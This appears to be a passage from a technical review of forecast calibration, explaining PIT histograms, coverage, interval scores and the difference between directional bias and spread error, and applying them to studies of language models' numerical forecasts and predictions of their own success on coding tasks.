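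Real histograms can be harder to read. Podsztavek, Jordan and colleagues, in *Automatic Miscalibration Diagnosis*, note that bias and wrong width are easy to recognize alone but can be very hard to recognize in combination, so they trained a small neural network to interpret the histograms. On two of the three real datasets they tried, the main problem was the shape of the forecasts, not bias or width. The model's forecasts were symmetric bell curves, but the network's estimates suggested that the outcomes had a long tail on one side.

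### A flat histogram from biased forecasts

A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. The meteorologist Thomas Hamill gave a counterexample in 2001, which Gneiting and colleagues worked out numerically. A master forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One always centres the forecast half a standard deviation too high, another always half a standard deviation too low, and the third centres it correctly but uses 1.3 times the correct standard deviation.

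For the student who forecasts too high, 21.7 percent of outcomes fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution. The figure is 3.7 percent for the student who forecasts too low and 4.8 percent for the one whose forecasts are too wide. The average across the three is 10.1 percent, close to the expected 10 percent, and by symmetry the average for the highest tenth is the same. The two biased students together produce a U-shaped histogram, the third produces a hump-shaped one, and the two shapes nearly cancel everywhere. The cumulative share of PIT values never differs from the ideal by more than about a third of a percentage point. Over 10,000 simulated forecasts, the master's 90 percent intervals contained 89.5 percent of the outcomes.

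The flat histogram correctly shows that the master forecaster has no directional bias on average, but it does not reveal that each forecast has an error that someone could correct by knowing which student made it. A language model could have the same problem if it guessed too high about health and too low about finance. Separate histograms for each subject would show these biases.

A flat histogram also doesn't show how much the forecaster knows. In the same simulation, one forecaster ignored all current information and issued the long-run distribution every time, which is equivalent to always reporting the base rate. Its histogram was flat too, but its 90 percent intervals were 4.65 units wide, against 3.29 for a forecaster who used all the current information. Gneiting and colleagues distinguish such forecasters with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), which adds up the Brier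 scores for the question "will the value be at or below this threshold?" over all possible thresholds. Lower scores are better. The best-informed forecaster scored 0.56, Hamill's 0.61 and the uninformed one 0.78.

### Histograms from a few quantiles

An analyst can draw a rough PIT histogram from a few quantiles, without the complete distribution. If a model gives a median and the lower and upper bounds of a 90 percent interval, these divide the possible outcomes into four regions, which should receive 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of cases. The 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles give six regions, with expected shares of 5, 20, 25, 25, 20 and 5 percent. The analyst then divides each observed share by the expected one, which gives 1 in every region for a calibrated forecaster. *Estimation of temperature and precipitation uncertainties using quantile neural networks* (2026) builds histograms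 from evenly spaced quantiles, then tests whether they depart from flatness by more than chance would produce.

Exact PIT values require an assumption about the distribution between and beyond the stated quantiles. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (2025) follows a common procedure that interpolates linearly between the quantiles and adds exponential tails outside them. The procedure, rather than the forecaster, then determines the finer detail between the quantiles and the entire shape of the tails, where a spread error matters most.

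Wide bins can also hide miscalibration. *On the Calibration of Isotonic Distributional Regression* (2026) examines wind forecasts from an AI weather model, converted into distributions by a statistical method. The PIT values clustered around fractions such as 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 when the bins were narrow, but wider bins largely removed these spikes and made the same forecasts look close to calibrated.

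Some quantities have a lump of probability on one value, such as zero rain in a day or zero deaths in a month. When the outcome is that value, the PIT value is a range, from the probability of anything lower to the probability of that value or lower, and the analyst spreads the case evenly over the range. Skipping this step can make unbiased forecasts look biased. In the scores tutorial, perfect forecasts of a quantity that could not fall below zero looked far too low, with about 19 percent of outcomes in the top tenth, until the calculation took the lump into account.

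A yes-or-no event is the extreme case, since it has only two lumps. Code "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1, and suppose a share w of the forecasts gives "yes" a probability p. Each "no" in this group spreads over the range from 0 to 1 − p, and each "yes" over the range from 1 − p to 1. If the event happens in a share o of these cases, the group adds a height of w(1 − o)/(1 − p) to the left of the point 1 − p, and a height of w·o/p to the right. The histogram therefore has a step at that point, of size

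w(o − p) / (p(1 − p)).

For yes-or-no forecasts, a flat PIT histogram has no steps, so every observed frequency o must equal its stated probability p. The difference o − p is also the distance from the diagonal on a reliability diagram, so the PIT histogram shows the same gaps, rescaled and harder to read, and adds no information. Errors at different stated probabilities produce steps at different points, so they cannot cancel and leave the histogram flat, as the errors in Hamill's example do. Resin and colleagues list the two kinds of calibration as equivalent for yes-or-no events.

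### Coverage and the interval score

Most studies of numerical forecasts by language models ask for an interval and report its *coverage*, the share of true values that fall inside it. Coverage can be read off a PIT histogram. For a central 90 percent interval, it is the share of PIT values between 0.05 and 0.95. The histogram cannot be recovered from coverage, because coverage does not distinguish misses above the interval from misses below it.

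Suppose a model's 90 percent intervals contain only 75 percent of the true values, and its errors follow a bell curve. The forecast standard deviation may be 30 percent too small, in which case 12.5 percent of the true values fall on each side of their intervals. Or the width may be right and the centre off by about 0.96 standard deviations, in which case 24.5 percent fall on one side and 0.5 percent on the other.

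Asking for intervals at several levels barely helps:

| Interval requested | Coverage if 30% too narrow | Coverage if shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 80% | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| 90% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 95% | 83.0% | 84.1% |

With 1,000 questions, each of these figures would vary by 1 to 1.5 percentage points by chance alone, so the two columns would be nearly impossible to tell apart. Both models would look overconfident on a chart of requested against observed coverage, the usual graph in this literature.

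Another weakness of coverage is that a model can reach any target by making its intervals very wide. The *interval score*, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, discourages this. For an interval that should miss a share α of the time, the score is the width plus, if the true value falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times its distance from the nearer end. Lower scores are better. For a 90 percent interval, the multiplier is 20. Raising the lower end slightly reduces the width by that amount, but adds 2/α times as much to the penalty whenever the true value lies below the interval. These two effects balance in expectation when the chance of a value below the interval is α/2. The same argument applies at the upper end, so a model gets its best expected score by reporting the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of its actual forecast distribution.

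In the example above, correct 90 percent intervals have an expected score of 4.13 standard deviations, compared with 4.78 for the narrow intervals and 6.23 for the shifted ones. The shifted intervals score worse than the narrow ones at equal coverage because their misses are larger. But the score alone can't show which error a forecaster is making, since intervals that are much too narrow could also average 6.23.

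### QuantSightBench

The largest recent test of this kind is *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026). It uses 1,000 questions generated from news articles, whose answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. One asks for the 2025 shortfall in the silver supply (117.6 million ounces), and another for the number of confirmed deaths in the crash of Air India flight 171 (260). Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. In the main setting, each model could search about 320,000 older news articles before giving a 90 percent interval.

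No model came close to 90 percent coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 79.1 percent, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4 and GPT-5.4 at 75.3. The lowest were GLM-4.7 at 62.7 and DeepSeek v3.2 at 61.5. Chance cannot explain these shortfalls, since the standard error with 1,000 questions is less than 2 points. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company.

Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the intervals are too narrow. Their prompt asked for a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, which would have let them check this. But their main measures are coverage and a version of the interval score computed on logarithms, and they do not count misses above and below separately. For a model with 75 percent coverage, counting the true values in the four regions defined by the bounds and median would help distinguish narrow intervals from shifted ones. Out of 1,000 true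 values, a calibrated model would have 50, 450, 450 and 50, from lowest region to highest. The narrow model from the example would have 125, 375, 375 and 125, and the one shifted too low would have 5, 165, 585 and 245.

When three of the models had to give 80, 90 and 95 percent intervals, the gap between requested and actual coverage grew with the level. In the table above, the gap shrinks as the level rises, from 17 to 12 points for the narrow model and from 18.5 to 11 for the shifted one, so neither a constant shift nor a constant narrowness fits these results. Qin and Andriushchenko explain the growing gap as a spread error in the tails, with the models widening their intervals too little when asked for more certainty. But the gap would also grow if a model misunderstood a fifth of the questions so badly that no reasonable interval would help, and was perfectly calibrated on the rest.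 Its coverage would then be 64, 72 and 76 percent.

When the prompt did not specify the 90 percent level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3 to 68.2 percent and Claude Opus 4.6's from 73.6 to 67.0 percent. These drops probably come from narrower intervals, as there is no obvious reason why leaving out the number 90 should move a forecast up or down.

The effect of more reasoning varied by model. With background information but no search, going from low to high reasoning effort raised coverage from 65.4 to 72.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 69.9 to 72.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5.1, coverage rose from 77.1 percent at low effort to 78.4 at medium, then fell to 76.0 at high. All the models tended to give wider intervals, relative to the size of the answer, where their estimates were further off, so interval width partly reflected how hard the question was.

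Coverage also fell as the true values grew. Most models covered more than 80 percent of values between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of those above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko see this as a failure to judge scale. Part of the drop may come from grouping questions by their true values. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem to underestimate death tolls in the worst disasters, because disasters that turn out worse than forecast are more likely to fall in that group. This effect may be small with quantities that range from fractions to millions. Grouping questions by the model's median forecast would avoid it.

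Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 68 percent coverage and a relatively poor interval score. Qin and Andriushchenko infer from this that its intervals were wide and still missed. But the score combines width with the size of the misses, so narrow intervals with large misses could score just as poorly.

### FermiEval and the plateau

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small, inexpensive models on their benchmark, FermiEval. It consists of estimation problems from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten (10¹³ for the pennies), and the models gave intervals in whole exponents. On average, the models' 99 percent intervals contained the answer about 65 percent of the time.

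Coverage hardly changed with the requested level. Intervals from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini covered 63 percent of the answers when the prompt asked for 90 percent intervals, 59 percent when it asked for 95, and 64 percent when it asked for 99. Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" to explain this plateau. They hypothesize that the model has a reasonable distribution for the answer, but that on each attempt it uses only a randomly positioned slice containing a fraction β of the probability, and reports the slice's quantiles as if they were those of the whole distribution. A 99 percent interval for the slice contains 0.99 × β of the full distribution, so coverage cannot exceed β at any requested level.

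With β at 0.65, the hypothesis predicts coverage of 58.5, 61.8 and 64.4 percent at the three levels. With 500 test questions, each observed figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the fit is fair. But other explanations predict exactly the same coverage. The model could be calibrated on 65 percent of the questions and give intervals that miss the answer on the rest. Or the tunnel could always show the low end of the distribution, in which case nearly all the misses would lie above the interval and the model would have a strong directional bias. Epstein and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the slice is equally likely to come from anywhere in the distribution. Like Qin and Andriushchenko, they do not report the misses on each side of the interval.

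Another result from the same work is better evidence of a spread error. For GPT-4o-mini, the researchers also built intervals from the token probabilities of the possible exponents. At the 90, 95 and 99 percent levels, these intervals covered 85, 89 and 90 percent of the answers. The model had therefore often given some probability to answers that its stated intervals left out, so it is unlikely that it was hopelessly wrong on a third of the questions. The new intervals had a better interval score than the stated ones at the 95 and 99 percent levels, but a worse one at 90 percent.

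The tunnel hypothesis predicts more than coverage. If the position of the slice is random, the interval should shift when the model answers the same question repeatedly. For a 90 percent interval, the 5th percentile of the lower bounds and the 95th percentile of the upper bounds should then give the correct interval, whatever the value of β. If the slice always came from the low end, repetition would not help. Epstein and colleagues prove that the method recovers the correct interval when the position is random, but they report no experiment on it.

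### Why successful widening does not prove narrowness

Epstein and colleagues then corrected the intervals with *conformal prediction*, which adjusts intervals using past errors. On 500 other questions with known answers, they measured how far each answer lay outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if it lay inside. For 99 percent intervals, they found the value that about 99 percent of these distances did not exceed, then moved both ends of every new interval outward by that amount. Coverage rose to almost exactly the requested level, and GPT-4o-mini's interval score at the 99 percent level fell from 238 to 109.

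People use conformal prediction because it works whatever is wrong with the original intervals, as long as the new questions resemble the old ones. So although widening the intervals solved the problem, this isn't evidence that the original intervals were too narrow rather than wrong in some other way.

The improvement from widening doesn't show whether a model's intervals were too narrow or shifted, as the two models with 75 percent coverage illustrate. To reach 90 percent coverage, each end of the interval has to move outward by 0.49 standard deviations for the narrow model and 0.60 for the shifted one. The interval score then improves by 13 to 14 percent for both. The narrow model's intervals are now ideal, but the shifted model's are 36 percent too wide and their misses still fall almost entirely on one side, as the early project forecaster's did after widening.

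The analyst could identify the cause by correcting each end of the interval separately, moving the lower end until 5 percent of past answers lay below it and the upper end until 5 percent lay above it. The narrow model's ends would move apart by equal amounts, while the shifted model's ends would both move 0.96 standard deviations in the same direction.

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. The models' 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 percent of the time. More reasoning made the intervals wider, but across all models it did not significantly improve coverage. When the researchers stretched each interval around the model's point estimate by a factor learned from other questions, coverage came close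 to 95 percent in most cases, which they took as confirmation of systematic overconfidence.

Hobor and colleagues also compared the models' estimates with the truth on percentage questions from NHANES, a US health survey. The median estimate was 18.0 percent, while the true median was 40.3 percent. Widening the intervals is a poor remedy for such a large directional bias, because a symmetric interval around 18 that reaches 40.3 also extends below zero, which is impossible for these percentages. The low coverage on these questions must come at least partly from estimates that were too low, although Hobor and colleagues do not say how much.

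### Which side the truth fell on

*OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a PIT histogram for stated forecasts. It uses 178 statistics computed from Glassdoor salaries, PitchBook company finances and NHANES health measurements. Most apply to unusual subgroups, such as the average weight of adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have high cholesterol, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data. Six models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, expressed their uncertainty about each statistic by choosing a type of distribution and its parameters. Their estimates were about as accurate as an average of five randomly drawn cases.

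Renda and colleagues divided each stated distribution into quarters of equal probability and counted how often the true value fell into each, which amounts to a PIT histogram with four bins. In all three datasets, more than 25 percent of the true values fell into the lowest quarter, so the models tended to guess too high. For PitchBook, the highest quarter also held more than 25 percent. This lopsided U shape suggests that the distributions were too narrow as well as too high.

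The models' width errors varied more across datasets than their directional bias. Renda and colleagues measured how many standard deviations separated the true values from the centre of the forecast. By this measure, the models were overconfident on PitchBook and NHANES but underconfident on Glassdoor. On PitchBook, even the best models needed about three standard deviations to cover 80 percent of the true values, whereas a calibrated normal distribution needs 1.3. The measure ignores direction, so part of the apparent narrowness must come from the high guesses. On Glassdoor, the distributions were too wide despite the bias.

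That result is limited because the statistics within a dataset are closely related, and most of the 43 from Glassdoor are averages for subgroups of the same jobs. A model that overestimates the general level of pay will guess too high on nearly all of them, so a test that treats them as 43 independent cases overstates the evidence. The direction of the bias also does not carry over to other questions. Hobor and colleagues also used NHANES, but they tested newer models on mostly different statistics and found that the models' percentages were far too low. Together, the two studies do not support a general preference for large or small numbers. They fit better with biases that depend on the subject, which could partly cancel in a pooled histogram, as in Hamill's example.

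No one appears to have published a PIT histogram with finer bins for forecasts that a language model stated in its answers. *Zero-shot Model-based Reinforcement Learning using Large Language Models* (2024) has a cumulative version for forecasts read from token probabilities, which plots the share of outcomes below each forecast quantile. Llama 3 8B continued numerical records of simulated physical systems, and its curve stayed close to the diagonal.

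Stated intervals can also come close to the right coverage when the model is given the relevant past data. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), GPT-4 received past returns for individual stocks and gave 80 percent intervals for the next month. Over 10,000 cases, these contained the actual return 76.9 percent of the time. Using the 10th and 90th percentiles of the past returns would have given 79.0 percent. GPT-4 was older and weaker than any model in QuantSightBench, so its better coverage probably reflects the easier task. The past returns showed how wide the interval should be, whereas a model asked about a plane crash or the silver market has to work that out itself.

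## Why the answer depends on which outcome is scored

Forecasts of a quantity have a fixed direction, since 23 weeks is always longer than 20. Yes-or-no forecasts often have no fixed direction, so the analyst has to decide which outcome counts as 1. That choice alone can determine whether the same forecasts show a spread error or a directional bias.

### One set of forecasts, two diagnoses

Suppose a model answers 200 yes-or-no questions, and the true answer to half of them is "yes". The model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent on 100 questions and 10 percent on the other 100. The answer it favours is right 70 percent of the time in each group, so the true answer is "yes" for 70 questions in the 90 percent group and 30 in the 10 percent group.

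One analyst scores whether the event happened. The mean forecast and the base rate are both 50 percent, so the forecasts have no directional bias. The gaps between forecast and observed frequency are +20 points in one group and −20 in the other, so the reliability term is 0.04, all of it from spread error.

Another analyst scores whether the answer the model favored was correct. A 10 percent forecast of "yes" is a 90 percent forecast of "no", so this analyst has 200 forecasts of 90 percent, of which 140 were correct. The reliability term is still 0.04, but it comes entirely from a mean forecast that is 20 points too high.

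| | Scored on "the event happens" | Scored on "the model is right" |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 50% | 90% |
| Base rate | 50% | 70% |
| Reliability: directional part | 0 | 0.04 |
| Reliability: variance part | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.04 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Swapping the labels on a question turns the forecast p into 1 − p and the outcome d into 1 − d, so the difference between them only changes sign. The Brier score squares this difference, so it stays the same, but the gap between stated probability and observed frequency changes sign. Scoring on correctness swaps the labels only on questions where the model favoured "no". Their gap goes from −20 to +20 percentage points, so it adds to the +20 gap on questions where the model favoured "yes" instead of cancelling it.

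Resolution and uncertainty both fall by 0.04 when the analyst scores correctness instead of events. The model sorted the events into a likely group and an unlikely one, but its constant 90 percent confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The model ties with a constant forecast of the base rate when the analyst scores events, but loses to it, 0.25 against 0.21, when the analyst scores correctness.

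Scoring a model on whether its favoured answer is correct can also hide a directional bias. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 80 and 20 percent equally often, and the events happen 95 and 35 percent of the time, respectively. Both forecasts are 15 points too low, a purely directional bias toward "no". But the model is right 95 percent of the time when it favours "yes" and 65 percent when it favours "no". Its overall accuracy is therefore 80 percent, which matches its 80 percent confidence in each favoured answer, so it is perfectly calibrated on this measure.

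The example shows that calibration of the chosen answer and calibration of the event are not equivalent even when there are only two outcomes, although *Classifier Calibration*, a survey of the field, describes them as equivalent in that case. Resin and colleagues list calibration of the chosen answer as strictly weaker. The remedy is to check each chosen answer separately, which would reveal the 95 and the 65 in the example. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) argues for this on the grounds that the recipient of a forecast knows both the answer and the confidence. A patient whose doctor predicts a particular disease with 60 percent probability wants to know how often such predictions of that disease are correct. The accuracy of 60 percent predictions about all diseases is less useful to the patient.

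In a 1982 study by Yates, 38 people picked the winners of 20 college basketball games and gave each pick a probability from 50 to 100 percent. Yates scored the event "home team wins", so a 70 percent pick of the visitors became a 30 percent forecast for the home team. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, or 65 percent, but the forecasts for them averaged about 51 percent, a directional bias of −14 points. Scoring the picks as right or wrong would have hidden how little weight people gave to playing at home. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasters suggests, though, because they all predicted the same 20 games, and the standard error of the home teams' share of wins is about 11 points.

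### What question-answering studies can't separate

Most question-answering studies score whether the chosen answer was right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) calls this the most common form of calibration for problems with several classes. Under this scoring, optimism about oneself and overly extreme beliefs produce the same gap between confidence and accuracy, a problem Moore and Healy found in research on people.

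Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, gave students two-option questions, such as whether potatoes grow better in cool or warm climates, and scored the event "my chosen answer is correct". For 62 respondents in China, the reliability term was 0.0289, of which 0.0213, about three quarters, was directional. If the two options were in random order, scoring "the first option is correct" instead would have turned most of the directional error into spread error, even though the students' beliefs would have been the same.

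Adding answer options doesn't stop overly extreme beliefs from raising a model's confidence in its chosen answer. Suppose the evidence supports probabilities of 50, 25 and 25 percent for three options, but a model with overly extreme beliefs gives 67, 17 and 17. Its confidence in its chosen answer is 17 points too high, although it has made no judgment about its own ability. Any such sharpening, which shifts probability from the less likely options to the likelier ones, raises confidence in the top answer.

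An analyst who scores all three options of a question can't find an overall directional bias. The three probabilities add up to 100 percent and exactly one option is right, so the mean forecast and the base rate are both one third, however bad the forecasts are. Kadavath and colleagues used both methods in one paper. Their calibration charts include the probabilities of all the options, while their expected calibration error for multiple-choice questions uses only the most likely option, so the charts and the error figure are based on different outcomes.

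For mixed sets of questions, Merkle and Hartman suggest averaging over every way of labelling the answers. This similarly removes nearly all directional bias, including any real lean toward "yes".

Evidence from people suggests that overconfidence in single answers doesn't require optimism about oneself. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues (1996), in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments*, describe a study by May in which students answered questions about psychology. They got 72 percent right, but their average confidence in each answer was 81 percent, 9 points too high. When they estimated the share they had answered correctly, the average was 63 percent, 9 points too low. Brenner and colleagues caution that the difference could come from the response scale or from the evidence people relied on for each judgment.

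Their own experiment kept the evidence the same. Students read a short personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive", and predicted answers to questions like "Do you enjoy gambling?" Some predicted the answers of one person with that profile and stated their confidence. Others estimated what percentage of people with that profile had given the more common answer. The two groups' numbers were practically the same and much too high, averaging 72 percent when accuracy was 60 percent. The students who estimated percentages seem to have overestimated how strongly personality predicts behavior.

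### When success has a fixed meaning

In the two-option studies, the option with the higher forecast probability is coded as 1. If the model's probability for "yes" drops below 50 percent, the scored outcome switches to "no", so the analyst never sees a confidence below 50 percent.

According to Moore and Healy, the errors can be told apart only if someone can be too sure of having done badly. This makes no sense when a question has only two options. Someone who is too sure they were wrong to call absinthe a precious stone is also too sure that it is a liqueur, and should have given that answer.

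The condition does hold when a model attempts a task. For example, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own, might try to repair a bug and be scored on whether the repair passes a set of tests. If the agent gives its repair a 10 percent chance of passing, it can't simply switch to an answer with a 90 percent chance, because knowing that a repair will probably fail doesn't provide one that works. "Pass" and "fail" keep their meanings whatever the agent predicts. If its forecasts average 90 percent and 70 percent of its repairs pass, its forecasts are biased toward its own success, and no defensible relabelling of the outcomes removes that bias.

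An analyst can also use a fixed coding for forecasts about the world, as long as they choose it without looking at the forecasts. For example, they could always score "the home team wins" or "option A is correct." If the options are in random order, though, a lean toward A reflects only a habit of picking the first option.

### Three leans

Three fixed rules for choosing which outcome to score matter most for language models. Scoring "the event in the question happens" can reveal a lean toward "yes", scoring "the better outcome happens" can reveal a lean toward desirable outcomes, and scoring "the model succeeds" can reveal a lean toward the model's own success. Most question sets don't separate these leans. For example, if a model is asked "Will your repair pass all the tests?", "yes" is also the better outcome and the model's own success, so a forecast that is too high could come from any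 of the three.

The table shows questions that distinguish between the leans. Each event happens half the time, and each lean adds 10 percentage points to the forecast probability of the outcome it favours.

| Question | Lean toward "yes" | Lean toward good outcomes | Lean toward own success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the regulator approve the vaccine? | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Will the regulator reject the vaccine? | 60% | 40% | 50% |
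| Will your repair pass every test? | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Will your repair fail at least one test? | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Will another model's repair pass every test? | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Will you break through the safeguard? | 60% | 40% | 60% |

To separate a lean toward "yes" from a lean toward good outcomes, a researcher can ask about the same event in opposite wordings, as in the vaccine questions. If the true probability of approval is t, the lean toward "yes" is a and the lean toward good outcomes is b, the two forecasts are

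t + a + b and (1 − t) + a − b.

The forecasts of approval and rejection add up to 1 + 2a, where a is the lean toward "yes", so a is half of the excess over 100 percent and can be measured before anyone knows the outcomes. Measuring b, the lean toward the good outcome, does require outcomes. The researcher subtracts the forecast of rejection from 1 and averages the result with the direct forecast of approval to get t + b, where t is the probability without either lean. The researcher then compares the average of t + b over many questions with how often the good outcome happened. The two wordings must be exact opposites, because if the regulator can postpone its decision, the answer to both questions may be "no".

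Asking about both passing and failing tests likewise distinguishes a lean toward "yes" from a lean toward the model's own success. A model that leans toward "yes" will be too optimistic when asked about passing and too pessimistic when asked about failing.

Reversing the wording of a question cannot separate a bias toward good outcomes from a bias toward the model's own success, because both lower the forecast of failure. To separate them, a researcher has to vary who succeeds or whether success is welcome. For example, a researcher could show a model the same repair twice, labeled once as its own work and once as another model's. The label has to be explicit, since Kadavath and colleagues note that a model in their setup could not distinguish text it had written from text supplied by someone else. The repair has to be identical in both versions because a model may have better information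 about its own abilities. When Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of similar ability to predict which questions they could answer, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

Another set could ask the model to attempt something most people would want it to fail at, such as breaking through a safeguard in a security test. A bias toward predicting its own success would raise its forecast of success, while a bias toward predicting good outcomes would lower it. However, finding a weakness in a test may be good news if it leads to a fix, so the researcher would have to specify which outcome counts as desirable.

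### Is the distinction only a convention?

For the 200 questions above, the difference between spread error and directional bias is a matter of convention, because relabelling the outcomes turns one into the other. Both descriptions lead to the same correction, since moving forecasts of 90 and 10 percent to 70 and 30 percent is the same as lowering the model's confidence from 90 to 70 percent.

When every forecast is for the same outcome, such as the agent's success, a spread error and a directional bias produce different forecasts. Suppose an agent completes 80 percent of its easy tasks and 20 percent of its hard ones. A spread error alone, if it doubles the agent's log-odds, produces forecasts of 94 percent for the easy tasks and 6 percent for the hard ones. A bias toward success alone, if it adds a constant 1.39 to the log-odds, produces forecasts of 94 percent and 50 percent. A test with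 only easy tasks therefore could not distinguish the two errors. On the hard tasks, the agent with the spread error gives up on work it would have finished one time in five, while the optimistic agent takes on work it will usually fail to complete.

Brenner and colleagues defend mean confidence minus accuracy as the simplest valid measure of overconfidence, because it doesn't depend on whether one plots accuracy against confidence or confidence against accuracy. On the easy tasks alone, this measure would be 14 points for either agent. On equal numbers of easy and hard tasks, it would be zero for the agent with the spread error and 22 points for the optimistic one.

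Fixing which outcome is scored still doesn't explain why a model leans one way. *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, a philosophical paper on calibration tests, argues that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong past judgments were but not to how rational they were. An agent that uses its information well can still overestimate its success on unexpectedly hard tasks, as Moore and Healy's students did after a hard quiz. Testing on unexpectedly easy tasks would help identify the cause, because an agent with a constant lean toward success would be too optimistic on those as well.

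## Forecasts of the model's own success

A model's predictions of its own success all concern the same outcome, so a directional bias in them can't be an artefact of how outcomes are labelled. Most research on such predictions uses programming tasks, because a program can check the result. In all of the programming studies below, models predicted success more often than they achieved it. This could reflect a real bias toward predicting success, or predictions that didn't account for how hard the tasks were.

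### Predictions before starting

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave Llama, GPT and Claude models 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task in one attempt, and attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off the hidden reasoning of newer models because those models might otherwise have solved the task before making the prediction. They also warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake".

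Every model's average prediction was above its actual success rate, which is a directional bias. Among the Claude models, the bias shrank steadily as general ability rose. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

Barkan and colleagues measured discrimination with the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Most models scored above 0.5. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so a model can rank tasks well and still be far too optimistic. For example, adding 20 points to every prediction would leave the AUROC unchanged.

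### The contract game

In a second experiment, the model's earnings depended on how well it predicted its own success. It received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct solution or lost $1 for a wrong one, and it saw the result before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the offers overall were worth taking. Accepting or declining every offer would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per offer.

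Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept far fewer contracts. By the fifth offer it was accepting about half, the ideal share, and its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. The other models whose profits grew a lot, mainly Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, improved their discrimination only slightly. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior, and its profit stayed near zero.

A little algebra explains how a model can earn more without getting better at telling tasks apart. If it accepts a share a of the solvable tasks and a share b of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer is

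(a − b) / 2.

A model that accepts every offer has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, however well it ranks the tasks. Suppose its AUROC is 0.7 and its predictions for solvable and unsolvable tasks follow two bell curves of equal width. If it accepts 90 percent of offers, it takes 96 percent of the solvable tasks and 84 percent of the unsolvable ones, and earns about 6 cents per offer. If it accepts only the half it rates most likely to succeed, it earns about 14 cents per offer with the same ranking. An upward bias costs money here because it puts too many unsolvable tasks above the acceptance threshold, and raising the threshold recovers most of the loss.

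Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold on its own stated probability. A player who cares only about average profit would accept any offer with a chance of success above 50 percent. The models were risk-averse and required a higher chance, so a modest drop in the successful models' predictions led them to decline many contracts. The models' choices were reasonable given their predictions, but the predictions stayed too high. Even on the ninth offer, every model's average prediction was above 50 percent.

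### Before, during and after a repair

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied bugs in real software rather than short functions. They sampled 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical repair changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex repaired 35 percent of them, Claude Opus 4.5 27 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 22 percent. For each model, a separate copy that could read files but not run code estimated the chance of success.

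After reading the finished repair, the copies gave average estimates of 73 percent for GPT, 61 percent for Claude and 77 percent for Gemini. Before any work began, Gemini's estimates averaged 99 percent. Discrimination was poor both before and after the work. The AUROC for estimates made after the work was 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. All three models discriminated slightly better before the work, when they had less information, but with 100 tasks these differences could easily be due to chance.

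Kaddour and colleagues also had the copies judge unfinished work. The table shows the mean overestimate in percentage points, followed by the expected calibration error (ECE), at three stages of the run.

| | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | +32 / 32 | +28 / 32 | +12 / 19 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +65 / 65 | +58 / 58 | +45 / 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +31 / 31 | +10 / 19 | −10 / 21 |

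Claude's average estimate fell from 58 to 17 percent, passing the true rate of 27 percent. It fell by 46 points for repairs that worked and by 38 points for repairs that failed. The drop therefore changed the bias from overestimation to underestimation without helping to identify the failures.

Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite trend. They had ten OpenAI and Claude models work through 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software bugs, and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more optimistic as they worked. Their estimates rose quickly on tasks they eventually solved and more slowly on tasks they eventually failed, so their AUROC first improved and then fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o became much less optimistic. Models that reasoned before answering were no better at these predictions than the others.

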